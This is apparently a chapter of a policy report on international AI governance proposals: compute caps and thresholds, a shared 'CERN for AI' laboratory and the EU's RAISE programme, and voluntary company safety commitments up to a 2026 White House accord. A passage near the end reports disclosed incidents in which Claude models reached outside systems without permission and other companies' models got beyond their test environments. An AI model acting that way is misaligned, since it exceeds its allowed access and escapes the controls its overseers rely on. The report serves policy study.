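McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest ones could still be above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov made this point on the forum LessWrong in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which had called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. backslashN worried that unmonitored computing power might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If one of Anthropic's strongest models took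 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a copycat would still need about 10^26.

The difference between 10^26 and 10^25 operations matters a great deal to inspectors. Under the earlier data-centre assumptions, 1,000 advanced chips would need almost eight years to complete 10^26 operations, so a small secret project would be pointless. The same chips could complete 10^25 in under ten months.

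### Lowering the number, or adding another test

Supporters of compute limits knew in 2023 that the limits would need updating. Miotti's treaty requires member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and states that dangerous systems will need less computing over time. Trager and colleagues also expected their licensing threshold to change. The EU and California laws provide for updates too. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, while in California a state department reviews the definitions every year but only the legislature can amend them.

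Lowering a threshold mainly affects costs. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, although IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the change to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this was about 100 times below the level of leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the burden would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his earlier claim that an Anthropic draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

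McCandlish's disclosure came four days after Sacks made the first of these arguments, and it weakens his comparison, at least for Anthropic's models. Sacks's concern for smaller companies is better founded. Under the earlier assumptions, 10^25 operations take about seven million hours on one advanced chip. At a rental price of two dollars an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A revenue test like California's would largely address that concern.

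Lowering a cap is much harder than lowering a threshold, which means more paperwork for the developers it newly covers. A lower cap outlaws models that were legal the year before, possibly after hospitals and businesses have come to depend on them. Member states would have to accept such losses repeatedly, based on research that companies prefer to keep secret.

The other reply is to combine compute with a test of what a model can do. The EU already does this to some extent. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below 10^25 because of its abilities or its number of users, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model does not pose the risk. Under the Anthropic draft bill, compute would determine which models counted as frontier models, but the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious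 injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

This works well for thresholds and licences. It is less useful for a cap, which is meant to keep a dangerous model from being built, because nobody can test a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool but describes drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Compute is a crude measure, but a government can apply it before training begins, which is probably why treaty drafters keep returning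 to it.

### Fuller drafts and calls for a ban

The treaty drafts have become much more detailed since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the earlier proposals and recommended a treaty under which projects above a compute threshold would need audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt a project if the risks were unacceptable. This would amount to international licensing, but the network that governments have built has no such power.

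In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published the most thorough proposal for a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, the figure Miotti had chosen two years earlier. It would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and require owners to keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips in a monitored facility.

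The institute's draft would also ban some AI research, including work on more efficient training, so that better algorithms don't loosen the cap over time. This ban would be harder to enforce than the cap, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, while a few researchers working on a new algorithm need little equipment. Governments would also have to supervise what scientists study and publish, which many people who would accept limits on data centres would oppose.

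In its proposal, the institute justifies such severe measures with the view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and asks how governments should respond even if the chance were only 10%. Aaron Scher, who presented the case in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, said the treaty has to be global because superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten people everywhere. He also argued that a plan for American companies to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

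These drafts are closer to what Kingdon meant by a prepared solution than anything available in early 2023, since a diplomat could begin negotiating from the text. But no government has publicly put one forward. The institute concedes in its proposal that the agreement "is not going to be implemented tomorrow". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a warning that its authors are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

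The Hugging Face incident brought new calls for a ban on superintelligence. Miotti (2026) wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti's 2023 treaty defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains". Regulators could confirm that a system meets this definition only by testing it once it was finished, so a ban would still need a limit on compute or research to stop developers from building one. A ban would also give up, perhaps for decades, whatever medical and scientific advances the forbidden systems might have produced. People who think the danger is small or distant have little reason to accept that loss.

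Anthropic's disclosure can support either side. If frontier models need less computing than outsiders thought, a ban is harder to enforce, and each year of delay makes it harder still. Opponents can argue that it is too late for a compute-based treaty, and supporters can argue that governments should hurry.

Some American lawmakers have gone further than the companies that favour limits on the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing frontier development in 2026, but the company's draft bill left such measures out. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could be written into policy. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the bill asked for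 far too little.

California legislators introduced two much stricter state bills on 7 December 2026, and neither is law. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers put into AI research, delay the use of new models for that research, and possibly restrict how fast capabilities advance. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 as a response to an urgent situation, but would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier.

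### Scoring caps and licensing

| Question | Worldwide compute cap | International licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Performs the function | No | No, though the EU applies common duties in 27 countries |
| Binding | No | Not internationally; yes in the EU and some American states |
| Frontier states take part | No | No, though American companies must follow EU law when they sell there |
| Staff and money | No | Partly: regulators in the EU and the states |
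| Documented link | No | No |
| **Outcome** | **Not adopted** | **Replaced by something weaker** |

A cap is meant to prevent certain models from existing, but under the laws that set compute thresholds, a company that meets its duties can train a model of any size. Even so, the thresholds could arguably also count as a weaker replacement for a cap, since they use the same unit and grew out of the same worries.

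Licensing has a closer substitute in the EU's rules, which partly achieve its purpose of making developers meet a standard before they reach the market. The rules apply to anyone who wants to sell to Europeans. Developers do not need permission in advance, but the Commission can fine them or require them to withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. Trager and colleagues had wanted to use market access to enforce standards. The EU does this with its own market, but without an international standard or any means of certifying other countries.

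## How the shared laboratory became a European programme

People who called for a "CERN for AI" in 2023 had at least three projects in mind. One was a public computing centre whose models anyone could use, another was a joint institute for safety research, and the most drastic was a guarded laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. By December 2026 governments had built none of them. The European Union had applied the name to the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a programme that gives scientists grants and computer time but has no laboratory of its own.

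The phrase "CERN for AI" is older than ChatGPT. For a time its only advocate was Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). He wanted an international project as large as CERN that would fund basic research and share the results worldwide. Part of the appeal was that frontier AI, like particle physics, needs very expensive equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that states could share the cost of a large computing cluster, and possibly of factories for next-generation chips.

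### Three laboratories with one name

A week after the pause letter of March 2023, the open-source group LAION published *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which had nearly the opposite aim. It argued that slowing public research would leave companies and states to advance in secret. It called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to fund a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Researchers would run the centre, and elected institutions would oversee it. The centre would publish its models, give researchers access to the training data, and do its riskiest work in laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology.

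Schuhmann and colleagues gave no price for the laboratory in their petition, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), which 3,627 people signed on openPetition. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, later estimated in *Building CERN for AI* that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units. Each unit holds two AI chips, so 100,000 chips would cost about €4 billion at that rate, before buildings, electricity and salaries.

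The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described that July would have started with those already worried about frontier risks, such as the American and British governments and the leading developers, and added more countries later. It would have published its safety findings. To encourage countries to join, it could have let member states jointly own its other inventions or license them cheaply.

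Ho and colleagues also considered how researchers could study a company's model without being able to steal it. Researchers who design tests for dangerous abilities can often use the same kind of access that customers have. Those who study a model's inner workings need its files, but may be able to use an older, less secret model.

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one shared laboratory should have the sole right to develop advanced AI. The proposal used the same limit of 10^24 operations as the draft treaty for a compute cap, which Miotti also wrote, but allowed the consortium to exceed it. Member states would order cloud providers to block anyone else's training runs above the limit, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

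Researchers at the laboratory would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs they could prove safe. They would stop and wait for a breakthrough if this failed. Otherwise, they would slowly build more capable systems. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, with no internet connection. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by prison sentences and could not do similar work after leaving.

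The United States and China might found the consortium with a group of supporting countries, but any state could join. Members would first share scientific discoveries, perhaps new medicines, and later the profits from more general systems. Hausenloy and colleagues did not say what the laboratory would cost or how members would divide the profits, and deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to it.

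| Project | Who would join | Stated cost | Who would own the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open computing centre (LAION) | The EU, the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing states | None | Everyone, through open publication |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Governments and companies worried about frontier risks, then a broad membership | None | Everyone for safety findings; members for other inventions |
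| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The US, China and any other state that signs the treaty | None | Member states, after a security review |

A government could not have built a single laboratory that met all of these proposals. LAION wanted to give its trained models away, while under the MAGIC proposal a scientist who did so could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for MAGIC's control over its technology, but CERN has authority only over its own site.

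### Public computers at home

Governments started to provide computers for AI research, mostly for their own scientists. In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. American researchers can apply for computing time, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies. Congress had asked for a plan for such a resource in 2020, so it did not originate in the 2023 debate.

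Britain set up its own AI Research Resource, whose first two machines are in Bristol and Cambridge. The larger, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 advanced chips, about a twentieth of what LAION had asked for. In January 2025 the British government promised to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

These programmes help universities that could not afford the hardware, but each country decides alone who gets access. They also have a narrower scope than a laboratory would. A footnote in the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) cites the American resource as an example of pooling "limited to data and compute", with no common research community.

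### From von der Leyen's promise to RAISE

In Europe, AI researchers had campaigned for years under the slogan "CERN for AI". A few days after the Bletchley summit, CLAIRE (now CAIRNE), a confederation of European AI laboratories, and the robotics association euRobotics published a plan. *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that the project would need about €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, or 12 times CERN's annual budget each year. A central hub would work with a network of research centres. EU members and associated countries such as Britain would pay, and Canada, Japan and possibly the United States could take part. The goal was to give Europeans trustworthy alternatives to foreign AI systems by 2030, under "European democratic control".

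The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed something smaller, a distributed institute focused on the use of AI by scientists in every field. CEPS's *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates their proposal for a "CERN for AI in Science" to March 2024.

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as Commission president, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". Her wording fit both the laboratories' hub and the advisers' network.

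The Centre for Future Generations tried to persuade her to back the larger version. Its 2024 report *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated that an institution able to build competitive general-purpose models would need €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. The report proposed one site for the researchers and one to five for the computers. At the time, the EU's eight shared supercomputers had some 32,000 AI chips in total, most of an older generation, while Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year.

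In its second report, in early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations recommended setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can create under its existing treaties to run research with partners. EU countries and their neighbours in the European Economic Area would be the first members, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Some programme directors would fund outside teams, as the American defence research agency DARPA does, while in-house teams would work on anything that needed secrecy. Member countries would keep control, and the institution would earn some of its income by licensing technology and renting out computers.

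This plan was far more complete than any of the 2023 proposals for a shared laboratory. It had a budget, a legal basis and a governing board, and it reached the Commission while von der Leyen's promise was still unfulfilled.

The Commission divided the idea between two programmes. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres that the EU, its member states and private investors would jointly finance. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, the number in LAION's petition. They are mainly meant to let European companies and researchers train large models. LAION had wanted to publish every model its centre produced, but companies that train models in a gigafactory have no general duty to publish them.

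The Commission next launched RAISE, in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme (European Commission, *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025). Of this, €75 million goes to networks of research groups and doctoral training. Another €600 million from Horizon Europe will buy scientists and start-ups time on the gigafactories.

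### RAISE in late 2026

A year after its launch, RAISE was still being set up. A project called SCIANCE, which began in January 2026 with €3 million, coordinates the AI-in-science side. Its ten working groups are drafting a research agenda, which will take until June 2028 according to the University of Siena's *Call for Experts* (2026). The first call for research networks closed in April 2026 (HaDEA, *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, 2025). DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists a further call, for €17 million, for research on AI itself. In June the Commission described RAISE as in its pilot phase and began looking for members of the programme's academic advisory board, with applications open until September (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

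In October the Commission asked companies and foundations to contribute models, computing time, software and data. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first to pledge support. These contributions will probably help scientists sooner than the gigafactories will. But the programme is meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, and it relies partly on gifts from Nvidia and Google DeepMind, two of the companies Europe depends on.

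The programme's future after 2027 depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission wrote in its strategy that it "will aim to provide significant and dedicated financial support" for AI in science, but named no sum for RAISE. It has also proposed a "moonshot" on next-generation AI in the successor to Horizon Europe. A Commission official said the moonshot would go beyond large language models, so that Europe could lead in the next type of AI instead of "trying to chase the train now", according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025).

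The member states must agree unanimously on the overall budget, and RAISE competes for money with farming, defence and poorer regions. Its timetable is a disadvantage because the working groups will finish the research agenda six months after the new budget period begins. Its supporters therefore have to ask for money before they can say in detail how it would be spent.

### How RAISE compares with CERN

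| | CERN | RAISE in its pilot phase |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A main site near Geneva | None; it links existing centres |
| Staff | About 2,500, plus thousands of visiting scientists | A secretariat paid from grants; researchers stay with their employers |
| Membership | About two dozen states with one vote each | No member states of its own; institutions apply for funding |
| Legal form | An intergovernmental organisation with its own treaty | A Commission initiative within EU programmes |
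| Money | About €1.4 billion a year | €107 million for the pilot, and €600 million for gigafactory time |

The figure for CERN is based on the comparison CLAIRE and euRobotics made in 2023. RAISE's pilot funding would cover CERN's costs for about a month. If we add the €600 million and spread the total over 2026 and 2027, RAISE's yearly budget is about a quarter of CERN's, though most of it pays for time on computers that other organisations will run.

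In February 2026, Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, accused the Commission of "playing with words". They credited CERN's success to six features: a treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, a scientific and a political delegate from each member state, long-term public funding, a single site, and a steady flow of scientists who work there for a time and then go home. They saw no "CERN model" in RAISE or the gigafactories, and called on a group of willing states to create a real one.

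Hoos and Irgens lead the confederation that had asked for €100 billion, so they are not neutral, but they are largely right on the facts. Of the six features, RAISE shares only the last to any great extent, because it pays for fellowships and exchanges between institutions. Its funding is mostly public but lasts only as long as the current programmes.

Whether RAISE should look like CERN is a separate question. The European Commission thinks Europe already has excellent laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data, but that they are scattered and poorly connected. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, spoke in Copenhagen of "connecting the dots" so that a biologist in Copenhagen and a climate scientist in Warsaw could both use large-scale AI. The Commission also prefers to build RAISE in phases because the technology and scientists' needs change quickly.

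For scientists who use AI as a tool, this is a good argument. A materials laboratory needs its own instruments and data, and would gain little from moving to a central campus. Even Hausenloy and colleagues, who wanted the most centralised laboratory of all, accepted that AI researchers can work remotely and that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might be enough.

The argument is much weaker for building frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all made their breakthroughs by combining huge computing clusters with dense groups of top researchers. Its paper *The RAISE trilemma* proposed a compromise, with a central hub for basic AI research and a network of programmes across Europe. That would suit both purposes, but the hub is the expensive part, and the pilot doesn't include one.

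Others at the Copenhagen summit complained about the scale and speed. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". Anna Kreshuk of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory said that Horizon projects still running had been defined before ChatGPT and could not easily change course. The Commission accepts Kreshuk's criticism and wants to let scientists redirect projects midway.

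Switzerland shows what the lack of a treaty means in practice. It helped to found CERN, hosts its headquarters and has a vote on its council. But its scientists can take part in RAISE only because Switzerland is associated with Horizon Europe, a status it lost in 2021 during a wider dispute with the EU and regained in 2025. The association has to be settled again for the programme that starts in 2028, so a Swiss university planning long-term AI research around RAISE cannot be sure of its place for more than a year. Swiss access to the gigafactories is also uncertain, because the EU can reserve strategic technology for its own members.

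### Why states did not pool frontier research

Unlike particle physics, frontier AI can earn its owner a great deal of money. Developers therefore have little reason to give their best models to a public laboratory, which would have to spend enormous sums to catch up without them. In January 2025 OpenAI and two partners announced that they would invest $100 billion in American data centres, about three times the budget that the Centre for Future Generations had proposed for a whole institution. The partners had not yet secured all of the money, but no government had offered an international laboratory a similar sum.

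Companies are cautious about sharing their models, even with each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, perhaps the closest that leading developers have come to joint safety research. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that each gave the other access only to models it had already released. A laboratory with staff from 20 countries would find it even harder to get access to unreleased models.

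Most people with the relevant skills work for companies. CERN can attract particle physicists with ordinary public salaries because it has the machine they need. AI researchers can find larger machines and far better pay in industry. Juijn and colleagues report that Google DeepMind was offering some top researchers millions of dollars in shares, and that more than 13% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe leave for the United States. Ho and colleagues suggested letting people hold posts at a company and the Safety Project at the same time. That would ease the staff shortage but could weaken the Project's independence from the companies whose models it studied.

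The third difficulty is that governments want the computers in their own countries. European countries had to build a particle collider together or go without, because half a collider is useless. But half a computing cluster can still train models, attract start-ups and serve local universities, so each government is tempted to build its own. A government that relies on a shared cluster abroad may also lose access to it in a crisis.

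LAION had addressed its petition to the United States as well as the EU, but European leaders increasingly treated a shared laboratory as a way to compete. By 2025 the Commission was presenting RAISE as a route to "technological sovereignty", and Russo told the Copenhagen summit that the aim was to outpace the United States and China. The EU could pool its members' money because it already had a common budget and institutions. The United States has no such arrangement with China or the EU.

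### Scoring the three laboratories

| Question | Open computing centre | Joint safety research | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the function | Partly: shared European computers and research networks | Partly: the safety institutes coordinate methods of testing | No |
| Binding | Partly: EU law covers the shared supercomputers, but RAISE has no treaty | No, but not part of the proposal | No, although the monopoly needs legal force |
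| Frontier states take part | No: neither the United States nor China | Partly: the United States but not China | No |
| Staff and money | Partly | Partly: mostly in national institutes | No |
| Documented link | Yes to the "CERN for AI" idea, through von der Leyen's promise; no to LAION's petition | No | No |
| **Outcome** | **Adopted in part** | **Adopted in part** | **Not adopted** |

The score for the open computing centre is the most debatable. Hoos and Irgens would presumably choose "replaced by something weaker", and they would be right if a single site is essential. But LAION mainly wanted to give researchers outside the large companies public computers powerful enough for serious AI work. The EU does this across many countries, though on a smaller scale and without promising to publish every model. The score could rise if the gigafactories open with a large share reserved for public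 research, or fall if the next budget does not fund RAISE.

RAISE barely changes the score for joint safety research, which is still based on the network of safety institutes. Safe and trustworthy AI is only one of many subjects the Commission wants RAISE to work on, and the pilot has no agreement with frontier developers for the kind of access that Ho and colleagues considered essential.

MAGIC needed a compute cap to create its monopoly on advanced AI, and no government adopted one. Unlike CERN and RAISE, the consortium also could not have started small. A laboratory for open science is useful with 12 members, but MAGIC would have had no monopoly if the United States or China had stayed outside it.

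## Company commitments in place of binding rules

While governments were setting aside plans for inspectors and licences, they kept asking AI companies for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. They produced six main sets between July 2023 and November 2026. Some of the promises cover work that an inspection agency or licensing authority would have done, such as having outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

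### How a voluntary commitment works

A government usually drafts the commitments, often ahead of a summit, and agrees on the wording with a handful of companies. Senior executives then sign the text or let the government announce their names. It is rarely longer than a few pages and lets each company decide how to carry out the commitments. For instance, a promise to test a model before release seldom specifies which tests to run or what result should stop the release.

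This is much faster than legislation. A government can get a commitment in weeks, without a vote, and companies based abroad can join.

Checking and enforcement of company commitments are weak. Companies mostly report on themselves, and academics, journalists and campaigners compare the promises with what the companies publish. A company that breaks its word risks bad publicity. In the United States it could also face a claim that it deceived consumers, but a breach is harder to prove when the promise is vague.

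Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking a transparency promise it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no regulator had the power to decide who was right.

### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to:

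1. have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, including for biological and cyber risks;
2. share information about dangers with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the files that make up a trained model) against theft;
4. make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
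7. fund research on risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then on the market, so few covered GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

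The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Several resemble the White House promises, but the code also covers publishing risk management policies, supporting international technical standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property. The G7 governments called on developers everywhere to follow the code, but companies did not sign it.

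On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading developers that governments should take part in testing frontier models before and after release. The developers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join this plan. The British government recorded the agreement in a chair's statement, which set no deadline for companies to hand over models.

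Politico reported that by April 2024 Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have given Britain's institute anything close to pre-release access to its models. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These tests were probably the most concrete result of any promise made in 2023, and they depended on agreements that each company was free to refuse.

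### Seoul and the promise to stop

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit. They included Zhipu AI of China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver of South Korea, as well as the large American developers. Four more joined later.

The signatories promised to assess a model's severe risks throughout its life, to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain how they planned to stay below those thresholds. If they could not stay below them, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework containing all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

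The Seoul signatories' promise to stop goes further than anything the companies agreed to at the White House, and in some respects it resembles a licence condition. But under a licence a regulator decides what is too dangerous. The signatories each set their own thresholds and judged whether they had reached them.

A company can also move its thresholds. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would announce any adjustment. It is understandable that a company doesn't want to be the only one to stop, but the clause means one careless competitor could weaken everyone else's promises, which is the problem an international rule was supposed to solve.

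### The OECD questionnaire

For its first 15 months, the Hiroshima code had no common way for companies to report how they were following it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Developers fill in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers online, where anyone can compare them.

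Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Japanese telecommunications companies such as NTT and KDDI. Their answers are easier to compare than 20 separate company blogs would be, but they are the companies' own accounts, and the OECD does not send anyone to check them. This is self-reporting, the least intrusive of the three levels of monitoring that Ho and colleagues described in 2023.

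### How well companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

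A low score, or even a zero, may mean that a company broke its commitment, disclosed too little about it, or made a commitment that hardly applied to its work. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Some signatories, such as Adobe, also do not compete to build the most powerful general-purpose models. The researchers concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

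*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, graded the frameworks that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published by then. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. No company scored above 35%. Most had not put a number on the risk they would accept or specified when they would pause development, although thresholds were central to their Seoul promises. A company that copied the best practice from each of the 12 frameworks would still have scored 52%.

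The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, asked a panel of outside experts to grade seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. The panel graded the companies' general safety practices, not whether they had kept any particular promise.

| Study | What the researchers graded | Companies | Highest | Lowest or average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House promises | 16 | 83% | Average just over 50% |
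| Stelling and colleagues | Quality of the published safety frameworks | 12 | 35% | Lowest 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices overall | 7 | C+ | Lowest F |

The gap between OpenAI's 83% and the highest framework score of 35% exists mostly because the scores measure different things. Showing that a company has a programme for reporting flaws is fairly easy, and much easier than writing a plan that a safety engineer from aviation or nuclear power would accept. None of these researchers could look inside the companies to check whether staff followed the plan when a release was due.

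All of these scores predate the incidents of 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. By disclosing these cases, the companies partly kept their 2023 promise to share information on dangers. But the incidents happened during testing, which was supposed to make the models safe to release.

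### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a new set of promises at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time. Mascellino calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

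Under the accord each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
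4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord organises oversight the way large companies already organise their financial controls, and it is more specific than the 2023 promises about who inside a company is responsible. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The external review is not entirely new either, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised outside testing of their models in July 2023, but the accord's auditor is to check the company's controls as well as the model.

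The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. According to the text quoted in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026), the companies and the president left open whether the accord's steps would become law, and the companies promised to take them either way. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

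The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

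These dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing than it was under most of the earlier promises. But a company could meet every date and still have no audit, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The company also chooses its auditor, and the auditor's findings go to the company's board. In early December, before the first deadline, nobody could yet grade compliance with the accord.

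Some experts objected to any reliance on self-policing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Shri Narayanan, also at the University of Southern California, was more favourable and thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

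### Talks on a joint safety body

Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing an industry body to set common safety standards for the most powerful models. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026) relays the report from The Information, a technology news site. The body might set checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models became more capable. Dario Amodei had just proposed something similar in his essay on pacing, which made evaluations, audits and studies of a model's inner workings conditions for going further.

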